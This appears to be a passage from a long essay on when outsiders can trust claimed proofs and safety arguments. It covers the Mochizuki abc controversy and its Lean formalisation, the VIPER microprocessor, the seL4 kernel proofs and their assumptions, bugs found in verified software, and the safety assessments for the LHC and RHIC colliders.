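The difficulty is real, and the code may not resolve it. Mochizuki divides the disputed step with an intermediate result, "3.11.5", that is not in the original papers. Lean can confirm that Corollary 3.12 follows from 3.11.5 even if no one has proved 3.11.5. If the critics doubt something that 3.11.5 depends on, checking the step from 3.11.5 to Corollary 3.12 will not answer them. In April Mochizuki wrote that the code was not yet ready for release, so outsiders could not see its assumptions.

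A casual search could give a more favourable impression. Slides from June 2026 on Lean's website list six notable projects, including "Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory — Mochizuki". The slides mark three of the six as completed, but not IUT. LANA's members have contributed some basic results to Lean's main library, but these are standard mathematics that nobody disputes.

A complete formal proof of abc in Lean would quickly settle the main question. But as Chow explained in a comment on Woit's 2025 post, no program can prove that someone who claims to have a proof doesn't have one. To refute the claim, Lean could only check a disproof of abc, and Chow doubts anyone believes one exists. If an attempt to formalise the theory failed, Mochizuki could blame Lean or the people using it.

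The abc conjecture may be settled without Mochizuki's proof. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of a stronger version, which he and a colleague found by making very heavy use of the company's AI model, Claude. According to *刚刚，Claude爆破数论领域，宣称解决abc猜想等数十个数学难题* (2026), on the Chinese news site NetEase, Alpöge first released 41 files that state the theorems without their proofs. A complete proof would let people use abc and ignore the dispute but, as with the four colour theorem, it would not show that the earlier proof was sound.

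### What recusal settled

RIMS said that Mochizuki had taken no part in judging his papers, and that a special committee led by Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa had handled them. This dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but Kashiwara and Tamagawa were also at RIMS, which runs the journal and would gain prestige if one of its professors had proved abc. The referees were anonymous, as is usual, and the committee did not publish their reports or an answer to Scholze and Stix.

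None of this shows that the committee was biased. Tamagawa is an expert in anabelian geometry, and in such a small field the people best able to judge a paper are often the author's colleagues. A committee can be scrupulously fair and still give outsiders little reason to believe its verdict. How much an acceptance should change an outsider's mind depends on two probabilities:

odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted if correct) / P(accepted if flawed).

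Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a proof is correct, and a journal accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs. If it also accepts 10 per cent of flawed ones, its acceptance raises the odds to 9 to 1. If it accepts half of the flawed ones, the odds rise only to 1.8 to 1. A committee is biased if its interests make it more likely to accept a flawed proof. Here the outsider doesn't know how likely the committee was to accept one. Recusal removed one reason to think the chance was high, but it could still have been high.

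A journal elsewhere could have handled the papers, or the committee could have published a reasoned answer to the objection. Either would have given outsiders something to assess besides the committee's good faith. Appel and Haken did better by asking a competitor to referee the computer part of their proof. Similar doubts arise when a laboratory employs the people who review the safety of its experiments, or when an AI company announces a proof by its own model.

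### Choosing between experts

Hardwig's layman relies on an expert whom nobody contradicts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the harder case of a novice faced with two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

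A novice cannot directly judge most of the arguments about Corollary 3.12. Goldman suggests watching the debate instead, because an expert who keeps answering objections that the other side cannot answer probably understands the subject better. In this dispute each side has answered the other, and Mochizuki has written far more than his critics. But length and fluency are poor guides, since someone can write hundreds of pages and still leave out a necessary step. A better guide is that Mochizuki calls the logic simple, yet specialists who spent more than a year on it with his colleague's help could not reconstruct it. Under O'Neil's rule about who has to convince whom, that is enough reason not to rely on the proof yet.

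Counting experts works only if they reached their views independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so the two probabilities in the formula are equal and their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are. Several of Mochizuki's supporters work closely with him. Fesenko and Hoshi, for example, were among his co-authors on a 2022 paper that develops the theory. These supporters have studied the papers and could have found an error, so their agreement counts for something, but less than that of experts who don't work with him.

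The same caution applies to the majority who doubt the proof. Many number theorists have never worked through the papers and rely on what Scholze and Stix wrote. Kedlaya says the widespread belief in their objection helped stop others from studying IUT. A hundred mathematicians who doubt the proof because of Scholze and Stix may add little evidence beyond the original two. The LANA members' failure to reconstruct the step is better evidence, because they studied the theory for themselves and Kedlaya did not accept the 2018 objection.

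Joshi, of the University of Arizona, takes a third position. He holds that Mochizuki's theory has a gap, that Scholze and Stix's objection is wrong, and that his own work completes the proof. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject this. A novice who counted Joshi as a supporter of abc would be right about his conclusion but would miss that he, like the critics, considers the published proof incomplete.

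Both sides have strong credentials. Scholze won the Fields Medal in 2018, Stix is a specialist in anabelian geometry, and Mochizuki is one of the leading figures in that field. Expertise in IUT itself doesn't give a novice a neutral way to choose between them, because almost everyone who has it learned the theory from Mochizuki or his associates. Anyone who doubts the theory will also doubt that mastering it qualifies someone to judge whether it is true.

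Each side's interests are easier for a novice to identify. Mochizuki has spent decades on this work, and his institute has endorsed it. Scholze also has a stake, because he has said publicly that nothing like Mochizuki's approach can work. These interests are reasons to discount what each man says in his own favour, but a novice can't tell from them who is right. Statements that go against a person's interest deserve more weight. Hoshi believes in the theory and works with Mochizuki, so he had reason to report that the LANA team had understood the step, but he reported that many of its members had not.

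Track records seem the most promising, because a novice can sometimes check them. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can look at the sky on the predicted day. A novice cannot check most mathematical results this way, and a good record of accepted theorems again depends on other experts' opinions. Mochizuki has such a record, including a celebrated result on curves from the 1990s. Voevodsky had one too, and his false theorem survived partly because of his reputation.

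A finished formal proof is the closest mathematics comes to the test an eclipse provides for an astronomer's prediction, although someone must still check that it states the intended theorem. In December 2020 Scholze asked for help checking one of his own theorems, about which he said he had "some small lingering doubts". Commelin's team completed the formal proof in July 2022, making only minor corrections to the original argument. This shows that Scholze was right about that theorem and willing to have his doubts tested, but it is not evidence about Corollary 3.12.

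## A chip and an operating system said to be proved correct

Few people need to use the theorem in the abc dispute, but buyers may depend on a seller's claim that a chip or a program has been proved correct. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory developed a microprocessor called VIPER. Its promoters advertised it as having a proof of correct design, but the proof was unfinished. The operating system kernel seL4 has had a complete machine-checked proof since 2009, and its makers publish a list of the proof's assumptions. Verified software can still fail, and most of the faults that people have traced were in parts that no proof covered.

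### VIPER's four levels of description

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, began work on VIPER after the ministry became worried that computer errors had caused deaths and would cause more. The designers kept the chip simple to make it easier to verify, and made it halt whenever it detected an error. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes a 1988 advertisement that called VIPER the first microprocessor on the market to have both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

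RSRE described the processor at four levels:

- The top level states what each instruction does. Given the contents of the memory and registers before an instruction, it specifies their contents afterwards.
- The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it, doing arithmetic and reading from memory.
- The block level describes the main parts of the processor, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit.
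- The gate level lists the individual logic gates and how they are connected. Two manufacturers, Marconi and Plessey, produced these designs.

To prove the design correct, someone had to link the top level to the gates without a break. John Cullyer of RSRE linked the top two levels with a proof written by hand. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn, of Cambridge University, to repeat the work in the proof assistant HOL. Cohn found that the major-state description was wrong, which made Cullyer's proof invalid. For example, the description had the processor check that the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched.

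Cohn corrected the description and completed a machine-checked proof in six months, using more than a million basic logical steps. The chips did not contain these mistakes, because RSRE had created the major-state level only to make the proof easier. Cohn then gave up on the next link, from major states to blocks, for technical reasons. That left the finished proof unconnected to the rest of the design, so it added nothing to the case for the chip's correctness.

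Cohn next tried to link the top level directly to the block level, and worked out a block-level formula for the result of each kind of instruction. The remaining step was to prove that these results matched the top level. For addition, the top level keeps the last 32 binary digits of a 34-digit sum, and the block level keeps the last 32 digits of a 33-digit sum. These fairly obviously agree, but HOL had no library of facts about strings of digits to prove it with, and other cases were less obvious. With limited resources, Cohn instead gave the formulas to the designers, who read them and found no clear errors.

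### Testing the gates

RSRE used simulation to link the blocks to the gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so when one input is 0, a single test with the other marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE called this method intelligent exhaustion. Tests that cover every possible input are as good as a proof. RSRE ran more than 6,000 patterns and found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But it never proved that the patterns covered every case.

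The method also breaks down for arithmetic. Suppose we want to test whether a circuit that adds two binary numbers correctly reports a carry off the left-hand end. If the leftmost digits are both 1 there is a carry, and if they are both 0 there is none, so each of these cases needs one test. If the digits differ, which can happen in two ways, the answer depends on the digits further right. The number of tests for numbers with n digits is therefore

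T(n) = 2 + 2T(n − 1).

T(0) is 2, because a carry may or may not come in from the right. This gives T(n) = 2ⁿ⁺² − 2, or 62 tests for four digits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore tested the 32-digit arithmetic unit as eight slices of four digits each, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the circuits that joined them.

Another gap lay between the simulations and Cohn's work. The simulations used a block-level description in a language called ELLA, while Cohn used a hand translation of it into another language, and nobody could prove that the two agreed. *VIPER project*, a retrospective on the work, reports that most of the difficulties arose in places like this one, where two parts of the work had to be connected. Hales's proof had the same weakness where his team copied a definition from Isabelle into HOL Light.

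### What the reviewers concluded

Brock and Hunt of Computational Logic, a Texas company, reviewed the project for NASA. They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although its makers had simulated and checked it extensively by the usual engineering methods.

Even a finished proof would have left out some of the features that made VIPER attractive for safety-critical work. The chip halts if the memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level specification does not represent time, so it cannot express this. The chip is also meant to halt when the result of an addition is too large to store. That rule concerns positive and negative numbers, but the formal specification does not mention negative numbers, so nobody could have used it to prove that the chip halts when it should.

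The reviewers were not neutral. Hunt had designed and verified a chip called the FM8501, and the report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavourably with the FM8501's successor. But John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote the foreword and conceded that the proof was incomplete. Cohn had already warned against calling the block model "verified". Both had strong reasons to defend the work, so an outsider could safely believe them about what was missing.

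None of this showed that the chip was faulty. Kershaw was confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests on actual chips. In 1989 RSRE used a better method to repeat the gate-level work on a newer version of the chip. This confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs to check. VIPER may well have been safer than its competitors, but it did not have the advertised proof.

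### A lawsuit over the word "proof"

Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry of Defence and marketed development tools for the chip. In January 1991 it sued the ministry in the High Court, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER, including by claiming that the design had been proved. The ministry contested the case. Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so no court ruled on what it meant to call the design proved.

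A judge would have had several meanings of "proof" to choose from. MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, wrote that the controversy revealed "fundamental disagreement about the meaning of 'proof'". An engineer might use the word for any combination of mathematics and testing that leaves no reasonable doubt. Brock and Hunt meant a derivation in formal logic with no missing steps. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove anything about a physical device, because it may wear out or break, and Kershaw accepted the point. By Fetzer's standard, the advertisement's claim about "the chip" would be false of any chip.

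Cohn, Kershaw and the reviewers disagreed about how much the gaps mattered, but any of them could have told a buyer which links had been proved and which had only been tested, so the buyer did not need to settle the argument.

Some recent claims about chips are more precise. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes a proof about CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with built-in memory protection. The proof shows that the design and a formal specification perform the same memory operations for any stream of instructions. According to the University of Oxford, the work began as a third-year undergraduate project.

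### What the seL4 proofs show

The kernel of an operating system, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the part that has full control of the hardware. If it fails, every program running on it can fail too. Heiser (2026), who helped create the seL4 kernel, explains in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and probably thousands of faults. seL4 has about 10,000 lines, because it does little more than share out the hardware and keep programs from interfering with one another. Drones, national security systems and a mass-produced electric car use it.

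Researchers in Sydney finished the first proof on 29 July 2009. They wrote it in Isabelle, which lets a user type "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they celebrate the date each year because they removed the last "sorry" that day.

The 2009 proof established functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what the specification allows in every situation. This rules out many common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years, not counting tools that could be reused. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs now run to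 well over a million lines.

A functionally correct kernel could still let one program read another's secrets if the specification allowed it. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives a full account of the later proofs, which include security properties. The specification, and therefore the code, prevents a program from changing data without permission (integrity), learning information without permission (confidentiality), or cutting off other programs' access to resources (availability). These guarantees depend on the system's configuration. For example, two programs with permission to write to each other's memory are not isolated.

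The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may give an ambiguous piece of C a different meaning from the one used in the proof. Verifying GCC would have been a huge task, so the team instead built tools to prove that the compiled program means the same as the C code. If GCC makes a mistake, the comparison should fail. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that some of the comparison tools offer less assurance than Isabelle.

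Which of these proofs a buyer gets depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later results. One is from Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), and the other is from Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

| Processor | C code follows specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled program |
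|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, completed August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2021 |
| 64-bit Intel | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

Even for one type of processor, the proofs apply only to particular settings. When Heiser wrote in March 2026, they covered seL4 running on a single processor core, while most modern chips have several. The people behind the proofs know that salespeople may leave out such details. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, warns that inappropriate claims "could have serious consequences in real systems".

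### What the seL4 proofs assume

The foundation's list of assumptions is written for readers with a technical background but no knowledge of formal verification. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, which control the hardware directly, are correct.
- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Caches are small, fast stores that hold copies of data from the main memory.
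- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system leave it in the right state.
- No device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory.
- Information passes between programs only through the channels that the proof's model of the hardware includes.

The foundation says that the last assumption is false. A program might work out a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the model does not include timing. The theorem is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. Another limit concerns virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs' memory. The team proved the conditions it believes are needed for the kernel itself to use memory safely, but Isabelle does not check that the list is complete, and the foundation tells readers that on this point "you have to trust us".

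In July 2026, one of the assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical fault that had been in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors. A program could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use, and because the kernel did not check for this, the whole system could crash. Verified configurations were affected too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that the verification implied "no kernel exceptions, crashes or other undefined behavior". The same article mentions the assumptions, but a reader who remembered only that sentence would have been misled.

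The fault was hard to exploit because a program needed a combination of permissions that the foundation's two standard frameworks for building systems do not give to their components. The same release fixed a leak between programs through one processor register. This leak also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching between programs works correctly.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The project is reporting on its own product, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so a critic could look for a counterexample. The record is impressive, but it excludes faults in behaviour that the proof assumes rather than proves, such as the one behind the 2026 crash. That exclusion is a fair way to judge the proof, but it makes no difference to someone whose system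 has crashed.

The list of assumptions also shows people where to look for faults. For version 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems the developers fixed.

### Where verified software has failed

seL4 is only one system, and its makers compiled its record. Outsiders have tested other verified software by trying to break it.

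In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

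One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the C program should. The wrong-code errors that Csmith found in CompCert were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not then cover. After CompCert's developers fixed them, Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time without finding another. They found no errors in the verified middle part, where every other compiler they tested had some.

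They did find a gap in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. Some PowerPC instructions contain a number that must fit into 16 binary digits, which limits it to between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The proof was sound for the processor as described, but the description didn't match any real processor. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

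For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols that the computers use to coordinate their work. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In Chapar, for example, the network could deliver the same message twice, which the proof had assumed would not happen. The researchers then built tests for these weak points that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ordinary testing would probably have caught most of the bugs if the developers had known what to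 test.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer tested lean-zip, a file compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean, in April 2026. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to look for faults. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with about 105 million executions in total, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks.

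Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

- The archive parser, which reads the labels in a ZIP file, believed whatever size the file claimed to have. A 156-byte file could claim to hold several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser.
- Lean's runtime, which supports every program written in Lean, could reserve too little memory. To store n bytes it reserves 24 + n, but the processor's numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total comes out as 23. The program then writes far more than 23 bytes into the space, which is the kind of fault attackers use to take over a computer. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, and every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault.

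One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. It would not have helped with either fault, because it covers only files made by lean-zip's compressor, and an attacker's file need not be one. The theorem alone would also not rule out a program that "compressed" data by leaving it unchanged, though the project proved other theorems too.

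In the three studies, the testers found no faults in verified code. This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, though testing can miss faults and the studies cover only five products. The studies also show that the places where verified code meets unverified code deserve the most testing. Faults in the checker, as in two of the 2017 cases, are rarer but could undermine any proof that relies on it.

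### What a buyer should ask

Suppose a hospital is buying an infusion pump that the seller calls "formally verified". The hospital cannot read the proofs, but it can ask the seller for written answers to these questions:

- What exactly does the theorem say, and which parts of the pump does it cover? If only the operating system kernel is verified, the program that works out the dose could still be wrong.
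- Does the proof apply to the version and processor in this pump? A seL4 proof for a 32-bit Arm board does not cover the same software on an Intel chip.
- Is every link proved, from the specification to the program that runs? If some links were only tested, the seller should say which ones.
- What does the proof assume, and who has checked each assumption for this pump? If it contains a device that writes directly to memory, for example, someone must make sure that the device cannot overwrite the kernel.
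- Who has tried to break the parts that the proof leaves out?
- Can an outside expert rerun the proof? For seL4 anyone can, but the manufacturers of VIPER kept their gate-level designs secret.

The answers about assumptions matter most, because so many of the known faults were in the assumptions or in unverified code. They are also the easiest for a seller to leave vague, but an expert can check them against the proof files. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, a system for proving that a computation was carried out correctly. After SP1's makers announced a formal verification in Lean, the foundation went through the code and listed what was proved and what was assumed. The text of the announcement, though not its headline, disclosed some unusual assumptions, such as the correctness of the part that joins separately proved statements.

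Buyers will probably need to ask these questions more often as proofs become easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and had found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody will read them all, so a user of one of these libraries needs a short, accurate statement of which properties were proved. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check that statement.

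The hospital can also put the seller's answers into the contract, naming the theorem, the version and the assumptions. If the pump later turns out to lack the promised proof, a court can compare it with the contract without having to decide what "formally verified" means.

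## The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

People who feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would destroy the Earth could not avoid the risk the way a hospital can avoid a pump if it doubts the seller's proof. The LHC is a ring-shaped machine near Geneva, 27 kilometres round, in which beams of protons collide almost head-on. Before it started up in 2008, CERN, the European laboratory that built it, published an argument that the collisions were safe. The argument relied on physical theories, estimates and observations of stars, which no proof assistant can check against reality, so it was not a formal proof. But as with a formal proof, outsiders had to decide whether to trust an argument they could not follow, made by people who wanted to go ahead.

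### The feared harms

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, considered four possible disasters for CERN:

- A microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC is far too weak to make one. In 2001, however, physicists calculated that it might make one every second if space has extra dimensions too small to notice.
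- A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei and convert them, until the whole Earth had become a dense ball roughly a hundred metres in size.
- Empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent collision might then create a bubble of more stable space, which would expand and destroy everything in its path.
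- A magnetic monopole, a particle with a north pole but no south pole or the reverse, might break up the protons it met.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Ellis and colleagues argued that collisions like those in the LHC have already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth. To match an LHC collision, a cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts of energy, some 7,000 times the combined energy of the two LHC protons. It needs this much because the particle it hits is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward.

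About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10²² have arrived since the planet formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their lifetime. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, has survived about a billion.

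This is strong evidence against vacuum bubbles, which would be just as destructive wherever they formed. It also works for monopoles, because their magnetic charge would stop them inside the Earth. Black holes are harder to rule out this way.

### Black holes that move slowly

A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light. It would be much smaller than an atomic nucleus, so if it had no electric charge, it could pass through the Earth, hitting almost nothing. At the LHC, the motions of the two colliding protons largely cancel, so a few black holes might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays is therefore only weak evidence that uncharged black holes made at the LHC would be harmless.

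Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close this gap. They thought it very unlikely that such black holes could exist. Physicists expect black holes this small to evaporate within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds through Hawking radiation, although nobody has observed this. Most would also start with an electric charge, and charged ones would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, which have come to no harm. A black hole could lose its charge, but only through a process that depends on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano still assumed that stable, neutral black holes exist and worked out what would follow.

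The result depends on the distance at which gravity changes from a stronger, extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. Giddings and Mangano measured it in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and found two limits:

- If the distance is less than about 200 ångströms, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have destroyed the white dwarfs that astronomers can see. White dwarfs are burnt-out stars, dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star in far less than a billion years. Many white dwarfs are older than that.

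One limit applies below 200 ångströms and the other above 15, so at least one applies at every distance and both apply between 15 and 200. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions, using the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars.

The argument depends on fewer observations than the count of cosmic rays suggests. Many white dwarfs have magnetic fields that slow cosmic rays down before they hit, and others are too light or too young to be useful. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Johnson (2009) reports that Giddings and Mangano identified eight suitable ones. Neutron stars are denser and provide further evidence, but their magnetic fields are even stronger. Johnson accuses Ellis and colleagues of exaggerating by writing that "the planet still exists". That sentence would mislead anyone who read no further, but their report later explains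 the problem of speed and relies on dense stars to solve it.

The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this rules out only quick disasters. In some of the cases that Giddings and Mangano excluded using white dwarfs, destroying the Earth might take tens of thousands of years. A more powerful machine also needs a new calculation. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) gives one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

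### The Brookhaven bounds and acceptable risk

CERN's reports put no number on the risk, but physicists had done so a few years earlier for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. RHIC collides gold nuclei, which raised fears about strangelets. In 1999 the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that theory ruled out a disaster. It also cited evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter.

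Speed was a problem here too, because a fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar rock before it could do any damage. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions leave slow debris, which ends up in newly forming stars. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, so the number of exploding stars limits how often such strangelets can form. They put the chance of producing one at less than 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or less than one in 50 million over its planned ten years.

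Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this does not follow. Multiplying their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year by 500 million years gives 1, so the bound allows a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point in that time. In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues described a bound of about one in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this description after Kent criticised it, but did not say in the revised version what risk would be acceptable.

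Kent multiplied each bound on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion. A bound of one in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000, the least favourable bound in Jaffe and colleagues' revised report, gives 60,000. These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk may be zero. But anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to accept a risk that large, and no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd", although expected deaths are a common measure in risk analysis.

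For comparison, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applied to everyone alive, the same standard limits the yearly risk to about 10⁻¹⁵, or about 10⁻²² if future generations are counted. Others would accept any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, which Kent puts at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. The bound from exploding stars is nearly low enough to meet the asteroid standard, but it is at least millions of times too high for the stricter ones. Knowledge of physics does not help anyone choose between these standards, and Kent wanted society to agree on one before an experiment was ready to start.

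### When the argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that a stricter standard does not solve. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. This is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we also have to consider that the argument may be flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(harm given a flawed argument) × P(flawed).

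Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of harm if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first part of the sum, for a sound argument, is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second part, for a flawed argument, is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The overall chance of harm is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the overall chance would still be about one in a million, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

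According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall chance that low.

Given how often published proofs turn out to be wrong, one in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out what one form of lithium would do.

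The formula's weak point is the chance of harm given a flawed argument, which nobody knows how to set. With the same report and the same chance of a flaw, the result depends almost entirely on it:

| Chance of harm if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| One in a million | About two in a billion |
| One in a billion | About one in a billion |

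There are good reasons to think this chance is tiny for the LHC. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as Kempe's did. The Brookhaven safety argument had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. Similarly, a mistake about white dwarfs would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from evaporating.

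Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument were flawed, the chance of harm would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. Giddings and Mangano's several layers of safety seem to provide one, but we can't just multiply the chances that each layer fails, because a mistake in quantum theory could make more than one of them fail.

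Another objection is that the formula could be used to forbid anything, since no argument is certain to be sound. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening a large enough disaster, however improbable. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The risks do not cancel in this way for colliders, because physicists had described how the harm might happen. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall chance of disaster in their example is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

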